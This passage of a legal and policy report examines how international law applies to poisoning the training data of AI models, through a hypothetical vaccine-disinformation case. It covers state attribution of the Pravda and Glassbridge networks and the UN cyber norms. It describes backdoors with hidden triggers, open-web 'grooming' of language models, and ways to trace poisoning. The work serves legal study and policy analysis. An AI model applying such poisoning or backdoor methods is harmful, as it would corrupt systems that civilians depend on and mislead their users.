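The other is the duty of constant care, which the Red Cross and Britain apply to military operations generally. It comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States has signed but not ratified, and the US manual barely discusses the duty. Kwik's framework relies on constant care to restrain poisoners who do not count as attackers, but the United States might not accept even this duty. Its manual does, however, apply the general principles of the laws of war where no specific rule exists.

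Bobenrieth and Watts want the Defense Department to clarify its position, partly because they expect that junior lawyers will have to advise on cyber operations in a major war. Other armed forces face similar uncertainty. Disagreement over what counts as a cyber attack kept NATO from addressing the question in a joint doctrine publication.

### Planting before the war

White thinks the laws of war deal reasonably well with poisoning during an armed conflict. The harder problem is poisoning before a conflict, when states have most reason to do it. An armed conflict triggers these laws, so poisoning data in preparation for one falls outside them, even if the harm appears later.

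In White's view, this makes data poisoning different from older forms of peacetime sabotage, such as contaminating the fuel of an armoured vehicle. Contaminated fuel has limited consequences for civilians, but poisoned data can spread from a military system to civilian ones that use the same dataset, and may be impossible to remove completely. Human rights law may forbid some of this, but it mainly protects individuals and is difficult to apply to what a state does abroad.

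The gap is narrower for backdoors than White suggests. If a state plants a backdoor in peacetime and supplies the cue during a war, the laws of war apply to the second act, which could be an attack under Kwik's framework. Poison that works without a cue requires no second act, so the poisoner may never do anything that these laws cover.

Some of the laws of war apply before a war begins. The Oslo Manual notes that states party to Additional Protocol I must review whether international law would forbid the use of new weapons they are developing or acquiring. A careful review might reveal that an AI weapon is unreliable because someone has poisoned it. But the duty falls on the state acquiring the weapon and does not forbid another state from poisoning its data. Sovereignty and the ban on intervention also apply in peacetime, though governments disagree about whether they cover a hidden fault.

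### The Martens Clause

White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. White notes that the clause refers to such cases and not to war as such. The International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which White takes as a sign that it can guide the law when technology changes sharply.

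Applying the clause to poisoning, White would ask whether corrupting data is compatible with basic humanitarian principles when it foreseeably undermines civilian systems or makes it harder to obey the laws of war later. The answer would depend on how foreseeable the harm is, how essential the affected systems are, and whether anyone can reverse or control the effects. This approach would shift attention away from whether data is an object or an operation is an attack.

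White acknowledges the orthodox objection that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict and so, like the rules on attack, does not apply in peacetime. Lawyers have also never agreed on what it requires. White accepts that it would supply no clear rules and would not solve the problems of attribution and enforcement. He still argues that the clause at least shows how badly a strict division between war and peace fits this kind of conduct.

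That may be a good argument for changing the law, but it does not help a government that discovers poisoned data today, because a disputed principle with no agreed content is a weak basis for countermeasures.

White and Kwik also seem to disagree about foreseeability. White considers the risks of poisoning data behind medical systems, aid deliveries or military targeting "neither speculative nor remote", whereas Kwik thinks even a month's delay can make harm too uncertain. The target may explain part of the difference. Someone who corrupts a known hospital system's data can predict who will suffer, which is usually impossible for someone who adds false text to the open web. Poisoning the open web would therefore be hard to condemn even under White's approach.

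### A difference of degree

On 12 and 13 November 2025, the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy organised the online workshop that Klonowska describes, to examine whether AI changes how international law applies to cyber operations. Some participants argued that existing law is generally sufficient, because AI makes such operations harder to detect, larger and easier to carry out but does not change the kinds of effects they can have. Klonowska reaches the same conclusion.

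Other participants were less confident. They said AI was developing too quickly to predict its consequences, and that the number of operations could overwhelm states' defenses. They wanted lawyers to revisit their conclusions as the technology changed.

The workshop's main conclusion conflicts with White's view less than it appears to. Participants were discussing cyber operations in warfare, where White also thinks the law mostly works. They also spent much of their time on AI as a tool for hackers, and brought up poisoning mainly as a new reason to settle the old dispute about data.

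Workshop participants agreed that it could be hard to foresee what poisoning an enemy's AI system would do. This exposes a weakness in Kwik's framework. If foreseeable harm makes a poisoner an attacker, a state that knows little about the likely effects has fewer duties than one that has studied them carefully.

They also discussed when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Most thought that someone who builds an AI tool for hostile use stops taking part once they no longer control or oversee it, much as a civilian who plants a bomb stops after leaving it, unless they are expected to do it again. By the same reasoning, an enemy could lawfully target a contractor who poisons data in wartime only while the contractor was doing that work. A contractor who finished before the war began would not have taken part in hostilities.

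## Whether it matters that no computer was broken into

Most of the legal arguments about poisoning concern a state that gains access to a developer's data. Kurosaki bases the case for a stricter rule of sovereignty on unauthorised access, and Corn and Jensen discuss corrupting datasets that Chinese developers already hold. A state that publishes text on the open web enters nobody's systems, because developers collect the text themselves. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes classical poisoning, which corrupts datasets that developers curate, from grooming, which floods public sources that developers later use. International law does not make this distinction, and the lack of a break-in matters under only some of its rules.

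### One case and four routes

Suppose State A wants people in State C to distrust a vaccine. It writes several hundred false articles about the vaccine's dangers and hides its own role. A company in State B trains a language model on text that includes the articles. Two years later, a public health agency in C uses the model to answer parents' questions, and the model exaggerates the risks. Some parents refuse the vaccine and their children fall ill. Assume that the articles caused the exaggeration and that C can prove A wrote them, although both would be hard to show in practice.

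A could have placed the articles on its own website, on pages that anyone can edit, or at a lapsed web address that a dataset still lists. It could also have broken into the company's systems. The table gives the likely legal answer for each route. "Disputed" means the answer depends on a rule that governments or lawyers disagree about.

| Route | Force | Intervention | Sovereignty | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
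| A's own website | Unlikely | Disputed: only if deception can be coercion | B: no. C: disputed | No |
| Pages that anyone can edit | Unlikely | Disputed, for the same reason | Country hosting the pages: probably not. C: disputed | No |
| Lapsed web address | Unlikely | Disputed, for the same reason | B: no. C: disputed | No |
| Break-in at the company | Unlikely | Disputed, for the same reason | B: disputed. C: disputed | Only if A also gathers information |

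The lack of a break-in makes no difference to the answers on force and intervention, because those tests depend on an operation's effects or the state's intent. The harm in C depends on parents' decisions two years after A published anything. That is very indirect for a use of force, though a large number of deaths would make the answer less certain.

A's conduct is not prohibited intervention on the narrow reading of coercion, because A demands nothing. *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (Czepulonis, 2025) describes the wider reading as taking control of a sovereign decision. A might meet that test if the model's answers wrecked C's vaccination programme, but probably not if they only made some parents hesitate.

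Espionage is the wrong category for all four routes because A does not aim to gather information. An intruder might copy files while looking for the right dataset, and the copying would be espionage, but adding the false articles would not be.

The route matters much only in the sovereignty column. If A breaks in, B has a claim under the African Union's view that access alone violates sovereignty, and perhaps under the tests that require an effect. If A uses its own website or a lapsed web address, the company's software visits A's pages and A never accesses a computer in B.

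Pages that anyone can edit are harder to classify, because A's text ends up on someone else's server, perhaps in a fourth country. The owner invited contributions, so the edit is hard to call unauthorised access unless breaking the site's terms cancels the invitation. Smulders considers the theory that disinformation itself intrudes on a state's territory because data travels through physical networks there. She rejects it as unworkable, since nobody could then separate disinformation from ordinary communication.

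The answer may also depend on where A's officials are when they make the edit. Jensen (2018) writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that, under the manual, a cyber operation violates sovereignty if a state's agents carry it out while physically present in the target country. Smulders applies this to disinformation campaigns. An edit that an official makes from a hotel room in C could therefore breach C's sovereignty, while the same edit from the official's own office might not.

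### Whether this is just propaganda

If A used its own website, its best defence is that it only published propaganda, which states have long tolerated. Smulders reports that the Tallinn experts thought propaganda generally does not violate sovereignty. Schmitt, who led their work, pointed to extensive state practice of spreading true and false propaganda during foreign elections. In *Existing International Law Applies Online and Offline*, a Cipher Brief interview about the experts' manual, the interviewee said it was unsettled whether merely spreading "fake news" is prohibited interference.

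The history is more mixed than this suggests. States agreed a convention on the peaceful use of broadcasting in 1936. In 1949 the UN General Assembly urged them to refrain from acts aimed at "subverting the will of the people in any State". Whitton and Larson wrote in 1963 that few rules were more firmly established than the peacetime duty not to spread subversive propaganda against another country. Smulders calls their book on international propaganda seminal. More recently, North Korea called South Korean leaflets and loudspeaker broadcasts an act of war.

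But the older rules were mainly about stirring up revolt or civil strife. The Tallinn experts make a similar exception for propaganda designed to incite civil unrest, which they thought would probably violate the ban on intervention. A false article about a vaccine contains no call to revolt. The UN's broader 1981 declaration does little to help C either, because several states opposed it and, in Czepulonis's view, it does not reflect customary law.

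C could reply that A hid its identity. Smulders counts persistent efforts to disguise a state's involvement among the signs of malicious intent. Intent is not strictly necessary for a breach of sovereignty, but she thinks it helps to separate unlawful interference from permissible influence. However, even if A had put its name on every article, the language model could still have repeated the claims without the name, and readers might not have learned the source. It would be unfair to treat a state broadcaster as covert because a foreign company's chatbot left out the source, unless the broadcaster was relying on the omission.

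Another reply is that A meant to make a product malfunction. Propaganda tries to persuade readers, who can reject it, whereas text that plants a backdoor need not persuade anyone and may be meant only to make somebody else's model fail. Propaganda is therefore a much better comparison for belief manipulation than for backdoors or general degradation. A's articles fall in between, because a parent who found them on the web would read them as ordinary propaganda. Showing that A intended a malfunction would weaken A's defence, but C would still need a rule that A had broken, and Corn and Jensen find none that bans sabotage as such.

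Self-determination is a people's right to choose its political system and path of development. A false claim about a vaccine has little to do with that choice, so this reply would be stronger if the agency had used the model to spread a false claim about an election or a referendum.

Ohlin, who studies states' false accusations of genocide, finds that sovereignty, self-determination and human rights fail to capture the particular harm of these lies. Ohlin suggests that a broader duty of good faith and honesty may apply to all international relations. Such a duty would suit cases without a break-in, because it depends on whether a state lied, not on how it spread the lie. But Ohlin is writing about what one state says of another, and applying the duty to anonymous articles about medicine would extend it considerably.

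### Whether A owes anything to the parents

Human rights law might protect the parents and children. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* distinguishes negative obligations, under which a state must not violate rights itself, from positive ones, under which it must protect people from others. A's duty would be negative, and the main obstacle to applying it is that the parents and children are outside A's territory.

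The Tallinn experts agreed that people have the same rights online as offline, including the right to hold opinions. According to Jensen, they also agreed that customary human rights law binds a state abroad only where it exercises "power or effective control". Most thought this meant physical control, which A does not have over families in C. A few thought it was enough for a state to control whether someone can enjoy the right. Even on that view, A's articles are only one influence on the model, and parents are free to ignore what the model tells them.

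C's duties are clearer. The experts thought a state must protect people from abuses of their rights by third parties, but acknowledged that some states dispute this. C's agency chose the model and offered it to the public. Parents might therefore have a better human rights complaint against their own government, for failing to check the model, than against the government that wrote the lies.

### Which state can complain

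A deceived the company in B, but B may have the weaker claim. As Czepulonis notes, the rule against intervention protects only states, so it doesn't cover an operation against a company unless the consequences reach the state's sovereign functions. Selling a chatbot also doesn't count as a governmental function for the purposes of sovereignty. If A did not break into a computer, B can complain that one of its companies wasted money on training, but it would struggle to name a right of its own that A had breached.

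C has a better argument, which is that A interfered with a governmental function, although A never touched a computer there and the agency obtained the model voluntarily. Smulders writes that public health policy is not necessarily such a function but that managing a crisis is, so C's claim would be stronger during an epidemic than in an ordinary year. She quotes Marko Milanovic and Schmitt, who argue that it does not matter whether a cyber operation makes testing for a disease physically impossible or misinformation fatally undermines people's confidence in the tests. On that reasoning, C can make its claim without showing that A broke into a computer.

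C might also complain about B. Van Benthem discusses due diligence, a duty that draws on the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. The court held that a state may not knowingly let anyone violate other states' rights from its territory. C would have an argument if B's security agencies found the articles in the training data and kept quiet while the company sold the model abroad, but not if B didn't know the model was poisoned.

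### Planting, training or harm

The date of the breach depends on which rule A broke. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a completed act breaches an obligation when the state performs it, even if its effects continue. If A violates the access rule by breaking into the company's systems, the breach happens that day, and the model's later answers are only consequences of it.

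A rule that requires harmful effects is not breached until those effects exist. The company's model might count as impaired once it has learned the false claims, so the earliest date of a breach would be the end of training. A does not interfere with C's governmental function until the agency starts giving parents bad answers. A has therefore probably broken neither rule on the day it publishes the articles on its own website.

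A few approaches would let a state make a claim as soon as the poisoned data is planted. Thailand's test covers effects that a state can reasonably expect, and Corn would judge covert deception of voters by its potential effect. The UN's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which Czepulonis treats as expressing customary law, condemns "any attempt" to disrupt a country's national unity or territorial integrity. That wording would help against planted separatist propaganda, but less against lies about a vaccine.

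Smulders shares Kurosaki's objection that effects tests come too late to prevent the harm. She would judge a disinformation campaign by its anticipated impact, considering the type of falsehood, the state function it affects, the audience, and the campaign's timing and scale. Under her test, a single false story would never be enough. She is proposing how the law should develop, not describing existing law.

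Under her approach, several hundred coordinated articles could count as a campaign. Timing and audience would be much harder to assess, because A cannot choose when the company releases its model or who uses it. When A publishes, it may not know whether the health agency in C will ever consult a language model.

The date of the breach affects what C can claim. If C finds the articles before anyone trains on them, it has a claim only if planting them was already a breach. If the breach occurs only when children fall ill, A may have deleted its website two years earlier. C could then ask for compensation, but it could not usefully demand that A stop publishing.

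### The company chose to collect it

A's lawyers would also say that the company caused the harm, because it sent the crawler, kept the articles, trained on them and sold the model. They would add that the agency chose to rely on the model and parents chose to believe it, and that A forced none of them to act as they did.

This has some support in how the Tallinn experts treated "honeypots", decoy files that defenders leave for hackers to find. A weaponised honeypot contains malicious software that runs on the hacker's system after the hacker steals the file. Jensen reports that most of the experts, though not all, considered these completely permissible. A could argue that a developer who takes text without asking accepts the same risk.

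However, the comparison is weak in two ways. First, a hacker has to break in to reach the decoy, whereas a crawler visits pages that A has opened to everyone. Second, the malicious software harms the thief, while A's articles harm families who took nothing.

The sabotaged software of the Farewell Dossier is a closer precedent. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen treat the episode as American sabotage even though the Soviet Union chose to use the software. The United States expected that choice, and its plan depended on it.

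A state that writes articles specifically for crawlers plans on developers training on them, which makes it harder for the state to blame the developers. A state that writes for newspaper readers has a better defence if a developer later trains on its articles, because it did not rely on that happening.

Smulders points out that a state can still be responsible when its conduct is only one of several parallel or cumulative causes, but that causation has proved exceptionally hard to establish for disinformation. It is even harder with a language model, because many people unconnected to A also publish false claims about vaccines, and the company may have trained on their pages too. Unless we assume that A's articles caused the exaggeration, C would have to show what the model would have produced without them. Only the company could test that, and it would have to train a second model to do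 so.

The victim's carelessness may affect the compensation even if it doesn't excuse A. Under the Commission's articles, reparation takes account of an injured state's own negligence. C's agency could have asked the model obvious questions about the vaccine before offering it to parents. Failing to do so would count against C more heavily in a case of belief manipulation than in one involving a backdoor, which ordinary testing would probably miss.

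### What computer crime law covers

Domestic law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has separate offences for unauthorised access and for damage. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies both offences to a user who poisons a machine learning service by sending it misleading feedback, with Microsoft's Tay chatbot as the example.

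When Siva Kumar and colleagues were writing, American appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Four read the phrase broadly, so that using a system for an improper purpose or against its terms of service could be a crime. Three required the user to get past a technical barrier. The researchers concluded that poisoning through feedback might be an access offence on the broad reading but probably not on the narrow one, because the user bypasses no such barrier. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, which it did in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

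So if A adds false text to an openly editable page, that probably isn't an access offence just because the site's terms forbid it. The case is even clearer if A publishes on its own website, since it accesses no one else's computer. Breaking into the company's computers would be an offence on either reading.

The offence of causing damage does not require access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Under the statute, damage includes anything that corrupts data or software or makes it less available. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning through feedback very likely met this definition. In SC Media's report on a conference talk by the same researchers, *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, poisoning is the only attack discussed that would count as damage.

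The offence less clearly extends to text on the open web. A user who sends bad feedback transmits it directly to the service, whereas A's website sends an article only when the company's crawler requests it. A prosecutor could argue that A knew crawlers would request it, but would also have to show that A intended to impair the company's data or model. This seems possible for a backdoor, but a false article does not obviously impair a dataset that already contains millions of other errors. If it did, many ordinary lies on the web might also be computer crimes.

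Contract law may offer more, according to SC Media, because a company can write terms forbidding any kind of attack on its models. But those terms bind only people who agree to them, and A agreed to nothing when it published on its own website. A may have accepted the encyclopedia's terms when it edited the encyclopedia, but that would give a claim to the encyclopedia's owner, not to the company in B or the agency in C.

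Any company that sued A directly would also face the question of state immunity. The Cyber Law Toolkit says it is unclear whether a company can sue a foreign state in a domestic court over economic espionage. It cites an argument that such spying resembles commercial activity, for which states do not have immunity. A company might make the same argument about poisoning meant to help its foreign competitors, but A's lies about a vaccine have no commercial purpose.

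## Tracing an operation to a state

To hold another state responsible for a poisoned model, a government has to connect the model's behaviour to particular text, the text to whoever planted it, and that person or company to a state. Each step needs different evidence. A developer's records may establish what a model learned without helping to identify a website's owner, and an investigator who knows the owner may not know who paid for the work.

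### From a model's answer to its training data

The simplest method is to search the training data for the claim or wording in question. A search can be very precise. The researchers who traced activists' text into FineWeb identified one page by a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. But finding the text shows only that the model could have learned from it.

Such a search also requires access to the training data. For Tilde's model, Bergmanis and colleagues could examine the 300 web domains that appeared most often in each language, but that check could miss a site that contributed only a few hundred pages. Outsiders who study a commercial model can search Common Crawl, but they don't know which of its pages the company kept.

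Memorisation tests, in which a model has to complete a known text, require only access to the model. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost certainly trained on a copy of it, though perhaps not the copy on the suspect's site. A short political phrase is weaker evidence, because a model might complete it correctly without having trained on it. Waight and colleagues allowed for this by also testing phrases from other kinds of Chinese web text.

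A failed test proves little, because models retain only a small part of their training text word for word. In Waight and colleagues' test, even the highest recall rate was just under one phrase in ten. DFRLab reports its tests as individual successes and failures, so they provide no error rate. DFRLab used a model that had not been through post-training, a process that can hide what a model has memorised. Few models of that kind and size are public, and the one it used was about two generations behind the leading systems.

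Neither method measures what a document did to a model. Training-data attribution methods try to do this. In principle, the effect of a document d on an answer is

effect(d) = log P(answer | D) − log P(answer | D without d)

where D is the full training data and P(answer | D) is the probability that a model trained on D gives that answer. A positive value means that the document made the answer more likely.

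To measure a document's effect on a model exactly, a developer has to train the model again without the document. A single training run of Tilde's model took about 1.5 million processor-hours, so researchers use approximations. Influence functions, one family of these, estimate from the finished model how its parameters would have changed if the document had counted for slightly less in training. The estimates can help researchers choose which documents to examine, but they can differ from the results of retraining, particularly for large models. Influence functions also require both the model's parameters and its training data, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model.

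Propaganda is especially hard to trace because so much of it is copied. If hundreds of pages carry a claim, removing one barely changes the model, so each page can look harmless when tested alone. Investigators would have to test all of a suspect's pages together. Even that might show little for the Pravda network, because it publishes nothing original. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network's sites, lists the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti among the sources the sites republish most. A model could have learned the same claims directly from the agencies.

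A backdoor is easier to trace once somebody knows the cue. Ordinary text rarely contains the cue, so a developer can search the corpus for it and then train small models with and without the matching documents.

### Who runs the Pravda sites

Investigators usually have more evidence when they ask who published a page. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, divide this evidence into technical traces such as shared servers, behaviour such as synchronised posting, and context such as who benefits from a message. They warn that a single technical match can be a coincidence. Payment records are often the strongest evidence, but getting them usually requires a company's cooperation or police powers.

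French investigators built their case against the Pravda network, which they call Portal Kombat, mostly from technical traces. VIGINUM, the agency that investigates foreign digital interference, began with one site aimed at France, and its *Portal Kombat* (2024) connects that site to four others aimed at Western countries. All five used the same server address in Russia, the same page code and the same design, and four were registered on the same day.

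Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, had the same browser icon and similar server addresses. This gave VIGINUM a "high degree of confidence" that both groups belonged to one infrastructure. VIGINUM then used the addresses to find 147 more sites, most of them older, that covered Russian and Ukrainian towns and regions, for a total of 193.

The way the sites published also suggested a common operator. In under three months, the five Western sites put out 152,464 articles, copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. Automatic translation had turned the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "the Column". VIGINUM took such errors as a sign that the operators were Russian or at least spoke Russian.

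In the second part of its report, VIGINUM named TigerWeb, a web developer in occupied Crimea. Archived versions of some older sites displayed the company's logo beside the Russian for "development and technical support". Some also gave an email address that belonged to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb puts its logo on the sites it makes for ordinary customers, but the logo had disappeared from the news sites, perhaps because the company wanted to hide the connection.

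A logo shows who built a website, but the builder may not run it. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with CheckFirst, reports stronger evidence. TigerWeb's own site had shared a Google advertising code with a group of the news sites, and such a code normally identifies the account that receives the advertising income. The older and newer sites also used identical software to load their articles.

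VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for someone it could not identify. DFRLab found an online review, in the name of one of the sites, that praised TigerWeb for building a Crimean news aggregator. This suggests that TigerWeb had a client, unless it wrote the review itself.

VIGINUM also found similarities with Inforos, a network of sites that the United States believes Russian military intelligence runs. Both networks almost stopped adding sites at the end of 2013 and began again around the start of 2019. VIGINUM says the pause could also have happened because Shevchenko had taken another job, though he held it for only about a year. VIGINUM could not formally establish a link between the networks.

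VIGINUM concluded that the Pravda network was "foreign digital interference", but this is not an accusation against the Russian state. One of the agency's officials told the French National Assembly that the category covers foreign actors whether or not they are states. The European Union's later sanctions listing, reproduced in OpenSanctions' *Tigerweb*, describes TigerWeb as the company that operates the network, whereas VIGINUM thought an unknown operator might be behind it.

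### Glassbridge and its unknown customer

Google had the same difficulty in November 2024, when it linked hundreds of fake news sites to four Chinese public relations firms and named the group Glassbridge. According to The Record's *Google takes down fake news sites*, Google thought the firms were probably connected to the Chinese government because they published consistently pro-Beijing content, behaved alike and had links to each other. It could not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* quotes Google as suggesting that the firms "may be taking directions from a shared customer".

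Later research makes a single customer look less likely. *Baybridge* (Charon, 2025), a study for a French defence research institute, found that two of the firms, Haixun and Haimai, sold 104 identical packages for placing articles in foreign media, and that dozens of other Chinese companies sold the same packages. Firms that resell each other's services would publish similar material on the same sites even if nobody directed them. Charon accepts that there may be high-level coordination but thinks local firms often act on their own.

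Charon also looked for ties between the firms' owners and the Communist Party. One of Haimai's founders shares a name with a Shenzhen academic on the city party committee's propaganda team. Charon thinks they are the same person but can't completely rule out a coincidence. Haimai's founders also registered a second company in a Shenzhen office block called the Armed Police Building. The address is weak evidence of a state tie, because the building's police insignia were gone by 2022, two years before the company registered there.

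Contracts should be better evidence than names and addresses. Graphika's *Glass Onion* links a related set of sites to 30 companies and three individuals, and reports evidence that they used the sites in contracts to promote the activities of party-linked bodies. But Graphika could not tell whether those bodies knew the sites imitated real newspapers. Clients often reposted the articles in China as proof of coverage by influential media, so an official who paid for one may have been trying to impress people at home. Several firms could also upload material to the same site, so its owner may not have written a given article.

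### When a company's conduct is the state's

Even when the publisher is well identified, a state is responsible only if the law treats the publisher's conduct as the state's. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its national and regional organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. If a Crimean ministry had planted the text itself, Russia would be responsible, since it treats the Crimean government as part of its own.

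State media are harder to classify. The test in Article 4 starts with a body's status under the country's own law, and state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. China is harder still, because a propaganda department may formally belong to the party and not the government. A court might well treat such a department as an organ of the state anyway, since it would be odd if a ruling party could avoid responsibility this way.

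For private firms, the main rule is Article 8. A state is responsible for a firm's conduct if the firm was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In *Nicaragua*, it held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels but was not responsible for their abuses, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use that test for state responsibility.

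A government is unlikely to supervise a web company closely enough to meet the stricter test. But the company's actions can also be attributed to the state if it acted on the state's instructions, and a single order to plant the text could be enough.

No published evidence shows that TigerWeb received such an order. Shevchenko worked for a company under the Crimean information ministry in 2015 and 2016, years before the sites aimed at Western countries appeared. DFRLab found that in 2021 TigerWeb built a website for a private property-valuation business, which the Russian occupation authorities in Zaporizhzhia appointed the following year. These connections make it plausible that some part of the Russian government is a TigerWeb customer, but they don't show that it is.

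Firms may also publish whatever they think officials will like. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry of for-profit companies that help the party manage public opinion, some of which are expanding onto Western social media. A firm that flatters the government hoping to win contracts is not acting on instructions. Smith and colleagues distinguish degrees of state involvement with the terms "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". Coordination comes closest to what Article 8 requires, while encouragement alone would generally not be enough.

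The evidence is much better for the campaigns that Israel paid for, because contracts and American registration records can show instructions directly. But the Hanover Institute says its sponsor did not choose topics or approve conclusions, so Israel could still deny responsibility for a particular false statement on the site.

### How much proof is enough

International law has no single standard of proof for attribution. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal asked for reasonable certainty. The International Court of Justice expects stronger evidence for graver charges, and in 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. Under that approach, a state would need weaker evidence to complain about a slanted chatbot than about a backdoor that had killed people.

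In the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice said that a victim could rely more on circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of the territory kept it from getting direct proof. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A victim of poisoning could argue that the contracts it needs are in Moscow or Beijing, but it would still have to prove that the planted text affected the model.

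Most accusations never reach a court, and governments act instead on intelligence assessments, which express probability in words. On the British government's scale, which Smith and colleagues cite, "highly likely" means 80–90%. Readers can easily misread the scope of such a judgment. VIGINUM's high confidence was about whether two groups of sites shared an infrastructure, not about who ordered them.

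A mistake can be costly for the accuser. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state has itself broken international law.

Governments generally do not have to publish their evidence. Britain, France and Germany have taken this view, although a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. Smith and colleagues note that governments may withhold an attribution to protect their sources. Governments may reveal more when the threat is serious enough. For instance, six months after the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal, Britain published an investigation that named two Russian military intelligence officers.

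France published its technical findings on Portal Kombat. According to Confrontations Europe (2024), the work of an inter-agency committee was decisive in the government's decision to denounce the network, and VIGINUM's reports helped make that possible. Because the findings were public, DFRLab and CheckFirst could check the link to TigerWeb themselves. Social media companies often name the people behind accounts they remove but do not release the technical data, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies are right.

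### Where a case is most likely to fail

For propaganda, the hardest step is usually linking the model's answer to the planted text. Investigators have good evidence that TigerWeb built and ran the Pravda sites, and a leaked contract could reveal its customer. But no leak from TigerWeb could show that a model repeats a claim because of those sites rather than TASS, Telegram or a web search. Only the model's developer could test that properly, by retraining the model without the sites, and it would have little reason to pay for that.

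After somebody finds the cue that triggers a hidden backdoor, the hardest step is tracing the documents to whoever planted them. TigerWeb left a decade of websites to compare, whereas a poisoner might need only a few hundred documents and could put them on other people's pages. Asking who benefits may not help, because the text may not favour any government.

A poisoner who broke into a developer's systems would probably leave more evidence than one who used public pages, because intruders often use recognisable tools and methods. From public pages, investigators might have only an archived copy, a web address and a date.

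## What could deter states

A government might decide against poisoning because it has agreed not to do it, fears how the victim would respond, or expects the poison to fail. All three reasons should deter backdoors more than propaganda. A backdoor's only purpose is to make somebody else's model misbehave, so a state that expects it to fail has no reason to plant one. A state that publishes propaganda usually wants people to read it too, so it loses little if no model ever learns it.

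### What states have already agreed

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN recommended 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. UN members have since agreed by consensus to be guided by them. Three of the norms could be relevant to training data. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a working group open to every member state, contains their wording.

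The supply chain norm fits best. It asks governments to do what they reasonably can to keep supply chains sound, so that buyers can trust the security of digital products, and to try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". Training data can easily be seen as part of a supply chain, and Sherman lists it among seven data components of the AI supply chain, alongside testing data and model weights. A backdoor is also a harmful hidden function in the ordinary sense of the words. But the working group explains the norm mostly through what a government can do at home, such as promoting good practice among suppliers and setting common standards. The norm does not expressly require states not to interfere with other countries' supply chains. It applies even less clearly to propaganda, because a chatbot that gives every user the same slanted answer has no hidden function.

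Under the critical infrastructure norm, a state should not intentionally damage such infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. Each state decides what counts as critical, so a government could designate a national text collection or an AI model that its hospitals rely on. Designation would not help much, because the norm covers only activity contrary to the acting state's "obligations under international law". The norm also requires damage or impairment, so a dormant backdoor raises the same difficulty as it does under the effects tests for sovereignty.

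Under the third norm, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". This could apply to a government that knows foreign spies are using servers in its country to break into a developer's dataset. It probably does not apply to a government that lets a propaganda company publish false articles, unless publishing them is itself internationally wrongful.

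Two of the three norms therefore depend on whether poisoning is unlawful, which is unsettled. The working group also states that norms are not meant to prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law". If Corn and Jensen are right that a state can lawfully corrupt a rival's data, the norms do not forbid it.

In the working group's list of threats, states noted a "worrying increase" in covert information campaigns meant to influence another state's processes and stability, and stressed the need to secure the data used to train AI models. These passages record shared concerns but do not commit any government to restraint.

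### The Global Mechanism

UN members now discuss the norms in the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on the subject. It began with an organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would run the working groups.

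The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Delegates made 324 statements, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the last day. They also adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 sessions. The Mechanism has not adopted a norm on training data, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* expects it to concentrate on carrying out existing norms. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block a new norm.

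Governments also disagree about whether the voluntary norms are sufficient or binding obligations are needed. In July, Russia pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session. The United States opposed creating a separate group on international law, as Kurosaki notes.

Two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. One will cover security challenges, which could include training data, and the other will cover how to help countries build their cyber defences. The European Union wants practical work on what AI means for cyber security, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs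 a new UN dialogue on AI governance, which may make it easier to connect AI governance with cyber security.

Propaganda would be harder to get onto the agenda of UN cyber talks than backdoors. In July 2025 states were still arguing over whether the talks should cover disinformation and data governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

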